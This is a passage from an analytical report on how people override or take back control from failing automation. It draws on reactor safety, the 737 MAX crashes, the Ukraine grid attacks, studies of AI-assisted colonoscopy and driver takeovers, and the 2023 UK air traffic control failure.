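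Other proposals would give plants more freedom. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that in November the NRC proposed removing wording that seemed to stop plants from replacing reactor protection systems under a procedure that does not require prior NRC approval. The NRC said the wording had given "a mistaken impression".

If a plant used this procedure, NRC reviewers would not necessarily examine the new system and its manual controls before installation. The draft also refers plants to a qualitative assessment of software failures. Under the 2024 review guidance, such an assessment is enough only for systems of lower safety significance, which a reactor shutdown system is not. The NRC would need to specify what further evidence it expects.

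### Knowing when to intervene

A common-cause failure can leave the protective equipment working but prevent people from seeing that they need to use it. The NRC's example is a digital upgrade to a control room's alarm panels. If the panels fail, analysts can calculate the risk by assuming that the operators never take the required action.

A misleading display can also cause people to override automation that is right. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the valve the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Another instrument led them to think that the reactor's cooling system held too much water. They therefore cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

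The light would have been more useful if it had shown the valve's actual position. Fleet displays are likewise more useful when they show each vehicle's actual state. During the Wuhan stoppage, a passenger's app still showed his trip as active while his car was stopped on an elevated road. An operations centre that gets all its information from the failed service may be misled in the same way, and its first reliable warning might come from a roadside camera or a phone call from the police.

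### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX pilots could reach two switches that disconnected the automation responsible for two crashes. The crew in the second crash used them and still lost control.

An airliner's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at its tail, tilts to help hold the nose up or down, an adjustment pilots call trim. On the MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In a defect shared by every MAX, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

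The pilots could trim the nose up with electric switches on their control columns, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS, although it stopped other automatic nose-down trim on the 737. To keep MCAS off, they had to cut power to the trim motor with two cutout switches between the seats, then move the stabiliser with a hand wheel connected to it by cables.

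In October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia successfully overrode faulty automation. According to a safety report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, they followed the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, switched off the electric trim and trimmed by hand until they landed. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft without switching off the electric trim, and it crashed, killing 189 people.

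Most pilots did not know about MCAS before that crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators then ordered airlines to relay Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa at 05:38 UTC on 10 March 2019. BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* reproduces the Ethiopian investigators' summary of what followed and includes the French agency's own comments.

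Shortly after take-off, the left sensor began to give false readings. At one point it showed the nose at 74.5 degrees to the airflow, while the right sensor showed about 15. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings no longer matched the first officer's. The captain engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, but it disconnected 33 seconds later.

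When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS activated for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, where a lower number means more nose-down trim. The captain pulled on the column with more than 90 pounds of force but used the electric trim for only two seconds.

MCAS activated again at 05:40:22. This time the captain trimmed up for nine seconds, enough to cancel the second command but not the first. During those nine seconds, the crew moved the cutout switches. When MCAS sent a third command at 05:40:43, the stabiliser did not move.

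The override had worked, but it left the stabiliser at 2.3 units, and the captain had to pull with about 80 pounds of force to keep the nose up. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft soon passed its 340-knot speed limit and reached between 360 and 375 knots. About a minute after the cutout, the first officer tried the hand wheel and told the captain it was not working.

The Independent blamed the aircraft's speed for preventing the crew from turning the manual trim wheel. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* was more cautious because the preliminary report did not establish whether the speed had stopped the wheel from turning or the crew did not know how to use it. BEA later concluded that the high speed and insufficient trim had made the forces on both the control column and the trim wheel unmanageable.

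This is physically plausible because the force of the air on a tail surface at a given angle rises with the square of the speed. At 360 knots it is about 2.3 times as great as at 238 knots, the speed the captain had selected. Manuals for early 737s described a way to make the wheel easier to turn: the pilots briefly let the nose drop, turned the wheel and pulled up again. But this crew was only about 1,400 feet above the airport when they used the cutout switches.

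Someone must then have turned the switches back on, because the electric trim began to work again. The crew made only brief inputs. Five seconds after the last one, at 05:43:21, MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabiliser to 1 unit. The aircraft dived and hit the ground within about half a minute, killing all 157 people on board.

### Was the override or the crew at fault?

AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* records that the Ethiopian investigators identified MCAS's repeated commands as the probable cause of the crash. BEA agreed about MCAS but thought the report should also have blamed the crew's actions. The crew had not followed the procedures for a stall warning or unreliable airspeed, and had not reduced thrust.

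The NTSB similarly argued, according to AIN (2022), that the pilots could have kept the forces manageable by using enough electric trim, even after they moved the cutout switches. FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB also criticized the investigation for not examining whether the pilots understood how speed affects those forces.

These criticisms explain why the override failed on this flight, but they also show how much the pilots had to do to make it work. The cutout switches disconnected the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS, so they had to correct the trim before using the switches, and keep the speed down, while a false stall warning and conflicting instruments suggested other problems. The earlier Lion Air crew did recover, but that doesn't make the override reliable enough to protect a whole fleet.

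Under the NRC's criteria, Boeing would have had to show that ordinary crews could do all this in time, with the same alarms and at the speeds the aircraft might reach. Testing the switches on the ground would have shown only that they cut the power.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days of the second crash. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once for each high-nose event, and limited its commands so that pilots can always counter them with the control column. These changes made the cutout switches less critical, which was safer than relying on pilots to use them perfectly.

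### Final authority and regular tests

MCAS showed the danger of an override that the automation can undo a few seconds later. But Three Mile Island would have been less serious if the operators had not been able to cut back the cooling so easily. When there is a safe direction, a person should therefore have final authority to move the system that way. For example, an operator should always be able to shut a reactor down, but stopping an automatic shutdown should be much harder. The NRC likewise gives safety commands priority when several systems control the same equipment.

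Pushing an aircraft's nose down prevents a stall at one moment and causes a crash at another, so neither up nor down is always safe. Designers therefore have to decide whether the pilots or the automation have final control in each situation, and the pilots need to know what they decided.

Regular tests matter because an override usually sits idle, so faults can go unnoticed. If a hand control develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average and technicians test it once a year, there is about a 5% chance that it will be broken when someone needs it. With monthly tests, the chance is about 0.4%. A useful test also disconnects the automation, its network and its normal power supply. Otherwise, the control may pass because it is relying on the system it is meant to replace.

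### Ukraine's power grid in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the companies' networks and stolen passwords that gave them remote access to the control systems. Some operators watched the cursors on their screens move as the attackers opened circuit breakers at one substation after another.

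The attackers also tried to prevent a quick recovery. They replaced the software in devices that passed commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers again. They wiped computers, interfered with backup power supplies and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

The companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power returned within one to six hours. The local controls were usable when the remote ones were not because they did not need the companies' network, the attackers could not undo the changes from a distance, and the staff knew how to use them.

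However, this restored only the supply, not the companies' ability to run the grid from a control room. They could not repair many of the damaged devices remotely and had to replace them. More than two months later, staff were still operating some breakers by hand. An engineer in a control room can switch several substations within minutes, whereas manual operation needs someone at each site and a way for them to coordinate. A larger attack could have left the companies with too few people to operate the substations by hand.

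Attackers can also plan for the manual response. In December 2016, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. According to a later analysis by the security company Dragos, the attackers also tried to disable relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents. If they had succeeded, engineers who restored the power by hand might have damaged the grid. The attempt failed because of a programming mistake.

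### Overrides as targets

The attackers in Ukraine used the same remote controls that let the companies' engineers respond quickly. A control that reaches more machines is more useful to both engineers in an emergency and attackers.

| Reach of the control | Main advantage | Main weakness | Possible safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local: one machine, on site | Can work without a network | Someone has to travel to each machine | Locks, seals and an alarm when someone uses it |
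| Remote: one machine at a time | Quick help from a distance | Depends on a data link, and one stolen password may open many machines | A different password for each machine, a second login check and a record of every command |
| Fleet-wide: every machine at once | Can stop a dangerous defect everywhere | One mistake or stolen login affects the whole fleet | Approval by two people, separate groups and limits on what the command can do |

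People can misuse local controls too. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. But they had to walk up to each car, and removing the cone let the car drive again.

A 2025 test in Norway shows how a way to stop a whole fleet can exist even if nobody intended to build one. Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, took two electric buses, one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and one from the Dutch company VDL, into a mine to examine them away from outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus through a mobile connection to update software and diagnose faults. This connection gave Yutong access to the battery and power control system, so it could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely.

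Ruter did not report that Yutong had misused this access, and Yutong said it complied with the law. But anyone who broke into Yutong's update system might gain the same power over many buses. Ruter found that it could isolate the bus from outside connections. It also planned stricter purchasing rules, firewalls and a delay on incoming signals, so that it could inspect updates before they reached the buses. Like a staged rollout, the delay would also hold up urgent fixes.

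An attack in Poland on 29 December 2025 affected remote control on a larger scale. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported that attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and damaged equipment connecting them to the grid operator. The operator lost its link to the farms, but they kept generating electricity. If they had shut down on losing the link, the attack would have taken them all off the grid.

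The attackers had got in through devices without a second login check, and some equipment still had its factory password. Changing passwords and adding a second check are cheap precautions. For equipment that only needs to send out readings, the NRC accepts a stronger precaution, a hardware device that lets data travel only one way. Engineers can then watch the system from outside, but nobody can send it a command by that route, which also rules out a remote override.

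Fleet-wide commands need more protection. An operator might require two employees to approve each one, but a break-in at the company's login server could expose both logins. If each employee has a 1% chance per year of having their login stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance that an attacker gets both in the same year is one in 10,000. If a tenth of that 1% risk comes from events that expose both logins at once (a beta factor of 0.1), the chance rises to about one in 900. The two approvals should therefore rely on separate systems.

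An operator could also divide a fleet of 1,000 vehicles into ten groups of 100, each with its own key. A thief with one key could then stop only 100 vehicles. If sending each command took a minute, the operator would need ten minutes to stop the whole fleet, which may be too slow if the vehicles are driving into people. Keeping all ten keys on one computer would be quicker but remove most of the protection.

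Limiting what the fleet-wide command can do avoids some of this trade-off. If it only tells each car to park at the next safe place, an attacker who gains access to it can't use it to halt cars on a ring road. The operator would still need an immediate stop for cars whose steering or perception has become dangerous, and could protect that command more heavily.

The operator also has to decide how the cars start again. If someone must reset each one on site, an attacker can't restart a fleet that the operator has stopped for safety. But after a false alarm, resetting 1,000 cars at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours of work, plus travel time.

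## Can people still take over after long reliance on automation?

A manual control that passes every test can still be useless in an emergency if the operator is out of practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem in industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits.

Bainbridge wrote that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong. Both tasks are hard for someone who no longer does the ordinary work.

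Physical skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. The operator also takes over when something is already wrong, so the task needs more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades too, and an operator taking over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has to act without that preparation.

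Monitoring an automated system is also hard. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An automatic alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.

Bainbridge suspected that the problem went unnoticed in the first generation of automated plants because their operators had learned the work by hand. She also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators would get the least practice. Her paper drew on the research of the time but gave few numbers. It left open which abilities fade and by how much, though later studies have measured some of this.

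### Airline pilots without their computers

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience, mostly in aircraft with a computer that manages the route.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. Only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer, turned off. Yet when they flew an arrival without either, they left the assigned course once in 48 assignments, missed the speed seven times and missed the altitude five times. With the autopilot on, they never left the course, missed the speed four times and missed the altitude once. They did worse by hand in the hectic minutes after an abandoned landing, when pilots in one test condition missed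 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. The researchers took away the route computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Four didn't set the final course printed on their chart, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. They could still work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

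Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and made an altimeter lag. All 16 pilots said something was wrong. The five who did not check the working altimeters all strayed from their altitude. In another test, every airspeed display in the cockpit was wrong. Fifteen pilots set off the stall warning at least once, and half set it off at least four times.

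These results fit Bainbridge's argument about knowledge better than her argument about physical skill. They also match a 1971 experiment in which people who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of the procedural thinking.

However, the simulator study had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it measured how well these pilots performed but not how much skill they had lost. The copilot had also been told not to point out problems, so a real crew might have done better.

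The pilots whose thoughts wandered most while the automation was flying made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep their skills by actively following what the computer does. That is plausible, but people who are easily distracted might also make more errors for other reasons.

### Doctors who find polyps with AI

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Some use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

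In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

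This observational study can show that detection fell after the AI arrived, but not that the AI caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but could not adjust for factors they had not measured. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients different. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera.

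The colonoscopies done with AI are another reason for caution. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. Perhaps the AI made up for only part of a loss of skill, but a change in the patients or the pace of work could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors might be moving their effort from spotting polyps to other parts of the examination, which would be harmful only if hospitals let the skill of spotting polyps unaided lapse. In their reply, Budzyń's team called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

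Other studies have not found the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one Japanese centre over three years, half of them done with AI. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates continued to improve. But the doctors' ordinary learning over those three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

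*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is quicker than counting adenomas because it doesn't require laboratory confirmation.

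| Pedersen and colleagues' doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. The data are consistent with a modest decline among the experienced doctors, though probably not one as large as in Poland. The result for the inexperienced doctors is less certain because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

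The studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that skill may dip while people use the AI and recover after they stop. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a sudden failure, because the AI would disappear while doctors were still used to it. None of these studies measured how doctors performed with their first few patients after unexpectedly losing the software. The Japanese team acknowledged in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the studies differ too much in periods, populations and methods to support a definite conclusion.

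### How quickly drivers take over

A doctor can pause if the AI fails, but the driver of an automated car may have only seconds to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators, with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver steered, braked or pressed a button.

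Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres. The averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer, and those with their eyes closed took about 1.2 seconds longer, although few studies tested closed eyes. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a warning by sound or vibration than to a visual warning alone, but few studies tested this either.

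Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. In the slowest case, drivers shown a 60-second countdown took about 20 seconds on average. They could presumably have acted sooner, so takeover time partly reflects how urgent the situation seems.

Averages can also hide the drivers who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that some participants took far longer than the mean to take control and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Participants also knew they were in an experiment, so they may have been more alert than a commuter after dozens of uneventful trips.

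Drivers who are slow to take over matter more when a whole fleet fails. Suppose 99% of drivers can take over within ten seconds. If one car has a fault, its driver will probably take over in time, but if a bad map update makes 1,000 cars hand over control at once, about ten will still have no driver in control after ten seconds.

### Why a quick response may be a bad one

These studies measure the time until the driver's first action, whether or not it was the right one. A driver who looks up from a film and brakes hard within a second gets an excellent time, even with a lorry close behind. One who takes four seconds to check the mirrors and change lanes gets a worse time but may avoid both the obstacle and the lorry.

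Drivers given more warning tend to take over more slowly but better, as Liang (2025) notes in a review. According to one earlier review described by Zhang and colleagues, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver; according to another, ten seconds seems adequate. The several seconds of warning that SAE International expects from a Level 3 car could be shorter or longer than either figure.

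Being aware of the road does not guarantee a good takeover either. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes studies in which drivers with better awareness did not consistently respond faster or more safely. Mental load and stress seemed to matter more. A driver who sees every car nearby may still not decide in time whether to brake or swerve.

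Researchers are also starting to study takeovers on real roads, where there may be no warning from which to time the driver's response. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Drivers often take over without being prompted, so the study measures the time between their first action and the system disengaging. Simulator times are a poor guide to such cases, because the driver has to notice the problem without a warning before deciding to take over.

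### Mode confusion

A person can be alert, skilled and quick and still do the wrong thing because they misjudge what the automation is doing, which is called mode confusion. In 2013, for example, the pilot of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 landing at San Francisco believed the automatic throttle would maintain the plane's speed, but his earlier actions had put it into a mode that did not. The plane became too slow and struck a seawall short of the runway, and three people died.

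Mode confusion was probably one of several causes of the crash of Air France Flight 447. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law, a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The other pilot had read out the change to alternate law, but nobody on board ever identified the stall.

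The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings from the angle sensors as invalid and the warning stopped. If the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

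BEA's final report gave several possible reasons why the crew did not recognise the stall, including difficulty understanding what the loss of protection meant. The pilots may also have thought they were flying too fast. Neither of the two pilots at the controls had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

The airspeed readings were probably wrong for less than a minute, so the crew had time to respond after the correct readings returned. But extra time helps only if people understand what they see. In Casner and colleagues' simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots given blocked airspeed tubes lowered the nose at the first stall warning, and 15 eventually diagnosed the fault. These results are encouraging, but the pilots expected a test and were not flying over an ocean at night.

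### Practice and drills

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. Some operators might have welcomed this. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

Practice has to include the skills that fade. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the simulator study sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but they left on the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. Casner and colleagues thought this was probably not enough and recommended more flying without the flight director, as well as practice in navigation and diagnosis.

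Even one practice takeover can help. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, drivers took over about a second faster the second time. But some of that gain may have come from expecting another request, since drivers who could anticipate one were also about half a second faster. An unexpected request several months later would better test what they had learned.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods without AI, in routine work or simulation, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it, but they did not test the proposal. The Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, and their detection rate still fell, so time without the system may not be enough unless people also get training and feedback.

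Drills can also become too familiar. About half the pilots in the simulator study said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three instrument failures no better than the other pilots did. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few faults. Bainbridge had recommended teaching general strategies instead, and giving trainees rare faults that only the trainer knows in advance.

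Practising with unexplained failures helps prepare staff for shared software defects, which are often new to everyone. In a drill, a robotaxi company could disconnect its operations centre from the main server without telling the staff which service had failed. They would then have to work out what was still running, as they would in a real outage.

### Earlier and clearer warnings

Automation can hide a growing problem by compensating for it. In 1985, an engine on a China Airlines 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot applied more and more control to keep the wings level until it reached its limit. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered.

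A display of how hard the autopilot was working might have warned the pilots. Bainbridge recommended alarms for unusual movements of this kind and thought automatic systems should "fail obviously". This is compatible with the A320's graceful degradation, because an aircraft can keep flying after a fault and still announce clearly which protections it has lost and what the pilots now have to do.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want medical AI to show its uncertainty. That could draw doctors' attention to difficult images, but it would not help with a defect that makes the software confidently wrong. Too many warnings can confuse people or lead them to ignore later ones.

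Research on driving supports handing control back to the driver early when the system's limit is predictable. A car travelling at 120 km/h can give a minute's notice by alerting the driver two kilometres before its motorway section ends. It can't give notice when a server fails or a program crashes without warning, so it needs an automatic way to stay safe until the driver is ready.

Two other remedies look less promising. Requiring operators to keep a regular log does not ensure they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Creating extra failures to keep operators alert may make them distrust the automation and check everything it does, which adds to their work.

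### What people can take back, and how soon

The evidence supports only rough limits, since most of it comes from simulators and a few professions.

| Time available | What people can plausibly do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | One simple, familiar action, such as braking or pressing a shutdown button | To be awake and at the controls, with a clear warning |
| A few minutes | Follow a known procedure, or diagnose a fault they have practised recognising | Recent practice, working instruments and little else to do |
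| After preparation | Run a complex process by hand, or do work they have not done for years | A briefing on its current state, and often retraining |

Shutting down a reactor by hand, as the Salem operators did, is a good task to leave to people because it takes one action and is safe even if they are mistaken. Choosing a gap in traffic at 120 km/h is a poor task to leave to them, even though a driver can put both hands on the wheel just as quickly.

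Bainbridge thought the response had to be automatic and reliable when a failure becomes dangerous within a few seconds. If engineers can't provide that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. For slower failures, a well-rehearsed first response can give operators time to think, but it has to be realistic under pressure, and the 737 MAX procedure was not realistic for the second crew.

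Preparation takes longest for people who never learned the manual job. All the pilots in the simulator study had learned to fly and navigate by hand before they relied on computers, so Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce that early training. If a company replaces its experienced dispatchers with people who have only supervised software, a ten-minute briefing won't prepare them to do the job manually. The company would have to train them before a failure, and train enough of them to cover every machine that might stop at once.

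## How much work can people take on when the whole system needs them?

Companies usually base the number of people they keep in reserve on their experience of ordinary failures. If a computer rejects a few flight plans an hour, a few trained staff can correct them by hand. But if the computer stops, every plan needs attention at once, and the same people face more than ten times the work they can do. This happened to UK air traffic control in 2023, and Waymo's remote assistants faced a similar surge two years later.

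### One flight plan stops two computers

Before an airliner crosses UK airspace, controllers need to know its route, height, speed and type. They get this from a flight plan, which the European organisation Eurocontrol sends to NATS, the company that runs the UK's en-route air traffic control. A NATS computer works out which part of the route lies in UK airspace and converts it for the controllers' screens. A second computer stands by as a backup.

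On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, NATS's flight planning system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) later appointed an independent panel to investigate the failure that followed. According to the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the problem began with the waypoints, the named positions that define a route. Eurocontrol had added waypoints to the airline's list, as it normally does.

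The software found where the flight would enter UK airspace, then searched for the waypoint where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

The software therefore calculated that the flight would leave the UK long before it arrived. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself so that it could not send controllers bad data. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and did the same, and both computers had stopped within about 20 seconds. They had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the supplier told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware failures.

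The system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without encountering this combination of waypoints. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the original 2018 software would have set this one plan aside for staff to enter manually and continued processing the rest. The supplier had left out the check needed to do this when it rewrote the software in 2021.

### Seven terminals and four hours of data

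Automatic processing stopped at 08:32. In a busy hour the computer handled about 800 flight plans, while people could enter only about 60. The control centre at Swanwick, in Hampshire, had seven terminals for manual entry, which staff normally used to correct the few plans the computer rejected. According to NATS's own investigation, all the incoming data now came out of a single printer, and staff had to translate it into another format as they typed. A second centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, had two terminals, but its staff had not trained to enter whole plans.

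Controllers still had flight plans for the next four hours, because another system always stores them. But stored plans go out of date as flights change their timing, route or height, so staff gave priority to updating the plans of aircraft already in the air. NATS concluded that a larger store would have made little difference. By the fourth hour, most of the plans controllers need are either new or out of date, so someone has to type them in anyway.

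NATS also could not wait four hours before limiting traffic, because some of the flights due after the store ran out would be in the air well before then. It could ask Eurocontrol to hold aircraft on the ground at European airports, but not to stop those already flying or those leaving from farther away. Managers therefore agreed at about 10:00 to limit traffic if the engineers could not fix the fault soon.

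The first limit, 360 flights an hour across the UK, took effect at 11:00. NATS cut it to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00 because the manual work kept growing as the stored data got worse. Its staff also picked out 365 flights that controllers could safely handle beyond these limits.

### Why the repair took six hours

The engineers' first attempts to restart the computers failed because the messaging system that supplied the plans kept resending the faulty one. It deleted a plan only after the computer had acknowledged it, so each time the engineers reconnected the two systems, it sent the same plan and the computer shut down again. The engineers had set up a queue to hold back new messages and thought that nothing was getting through, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complicated fault.

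NATS also called in its experts one level at a time. The specialist on call was at home for the bank holiday and tried to help remotely before driving in, reaching Swanwick at 11:47. Six minutes later, NATS called the engineer who knew the system best. It contacted the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. Within about 20 minutes, the supplier had a plan to move the waiting messages into a separate queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, after tests and a delay caused partly by a password problem.

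Having the specialist on site from the start would have saved about an hour and a half. NATS points out that this would probably not have prevented the first traffic limit. But if everything else had happened at the same pace, automatic processing would have returned at about 12:50, just before the tightest limit took effect. Calling the supplier while the specialist was still driving would also have saved time, without extra staff.

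### Safe flights and stranded passengers

NATS checked the day's radar data and safety reports and found no flight safety event caused by the failure. But the CAA estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

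NATS protected the aircraft in the air by cutting traffic to a level that people could manage, which left passengers stuck on the ground. The fallback kept flights safe but did very little to keep the service going.

Regulators can miss this difference if they ask only whether a fallback is safe. The CAA had chosen not to audit changes to the flight-plan system, partly because it expected a failure to have little effect on safety. The panel did not dispute that judgement but recommended that, when deciding what to audit, the CAA also consider how much traffic a system's fallback can support.

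The disruption lasted much longer than the fault. NATS lifted the last limit at 18:03, but by 20:30 Gatwick was expecting four arrivals an hour instead of about 20, because airlines had cancelled many flights. Some passengers did not get home until the following weekend. Airlines told the panel that an earlier warning would have helped them prepare, and several smaller airports first heard about the failure from the news. NATS worried that warning about every possible problem would cause more disruption than it prevented.

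### Would 200 more staff have been worth it?

The panel asked NATS what it would take to do the computer's work by hand. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff on a round-the-clock roster for the busiest seven months of the year, at an annual cost of £10.75 million. These staff could replace about 80% of the automatic capacity.

On cost alone, the extra staff are less extravagant than they sound. If they could have prevented the whole loss of £75 million to £100 million, one such failure every seven to nine years would justify the expense. The system had been running for almost five years when it failed. However, 80% of normal capacity would not have been enough on one of the busiest days of the year, so the staff would have prevented only part of the loss, and failures would have to happen more often than that for them to pay for themselves.

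NATS had a stronger objection on safety grounds, arguing that so much typing would introduce more errors into the data that controllers rely on. Airlines also change their plans more often during a disruption, which adds to the typing. The CAA panel accepted that the expansion was not justified on safety or cost grounds.

That seems right, especially since the flight-plan computer is only one of about 270 systems that NATS runs. The 200 people would be no help if a radar or radio system failed. They would also spend most of their time waiting for a failure, so they would need regular practice to stay quick and accurate.

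The panel still thought the existing arrangements were inadequate. It asked NATS to look for smaller improvements that would keep more airspace open, and for better engineering cover at busy times. NATS had estimated that keeping a specialist on site at both centres all year would take 102 more engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel thought this might not be worthwhile all year but saw a case for it in summer. Unlike the typists, who could only lessen the effects of one kind of failure, these engineers could shorten several kinds.

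### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The checks had worked well enough in smaller power cuts.

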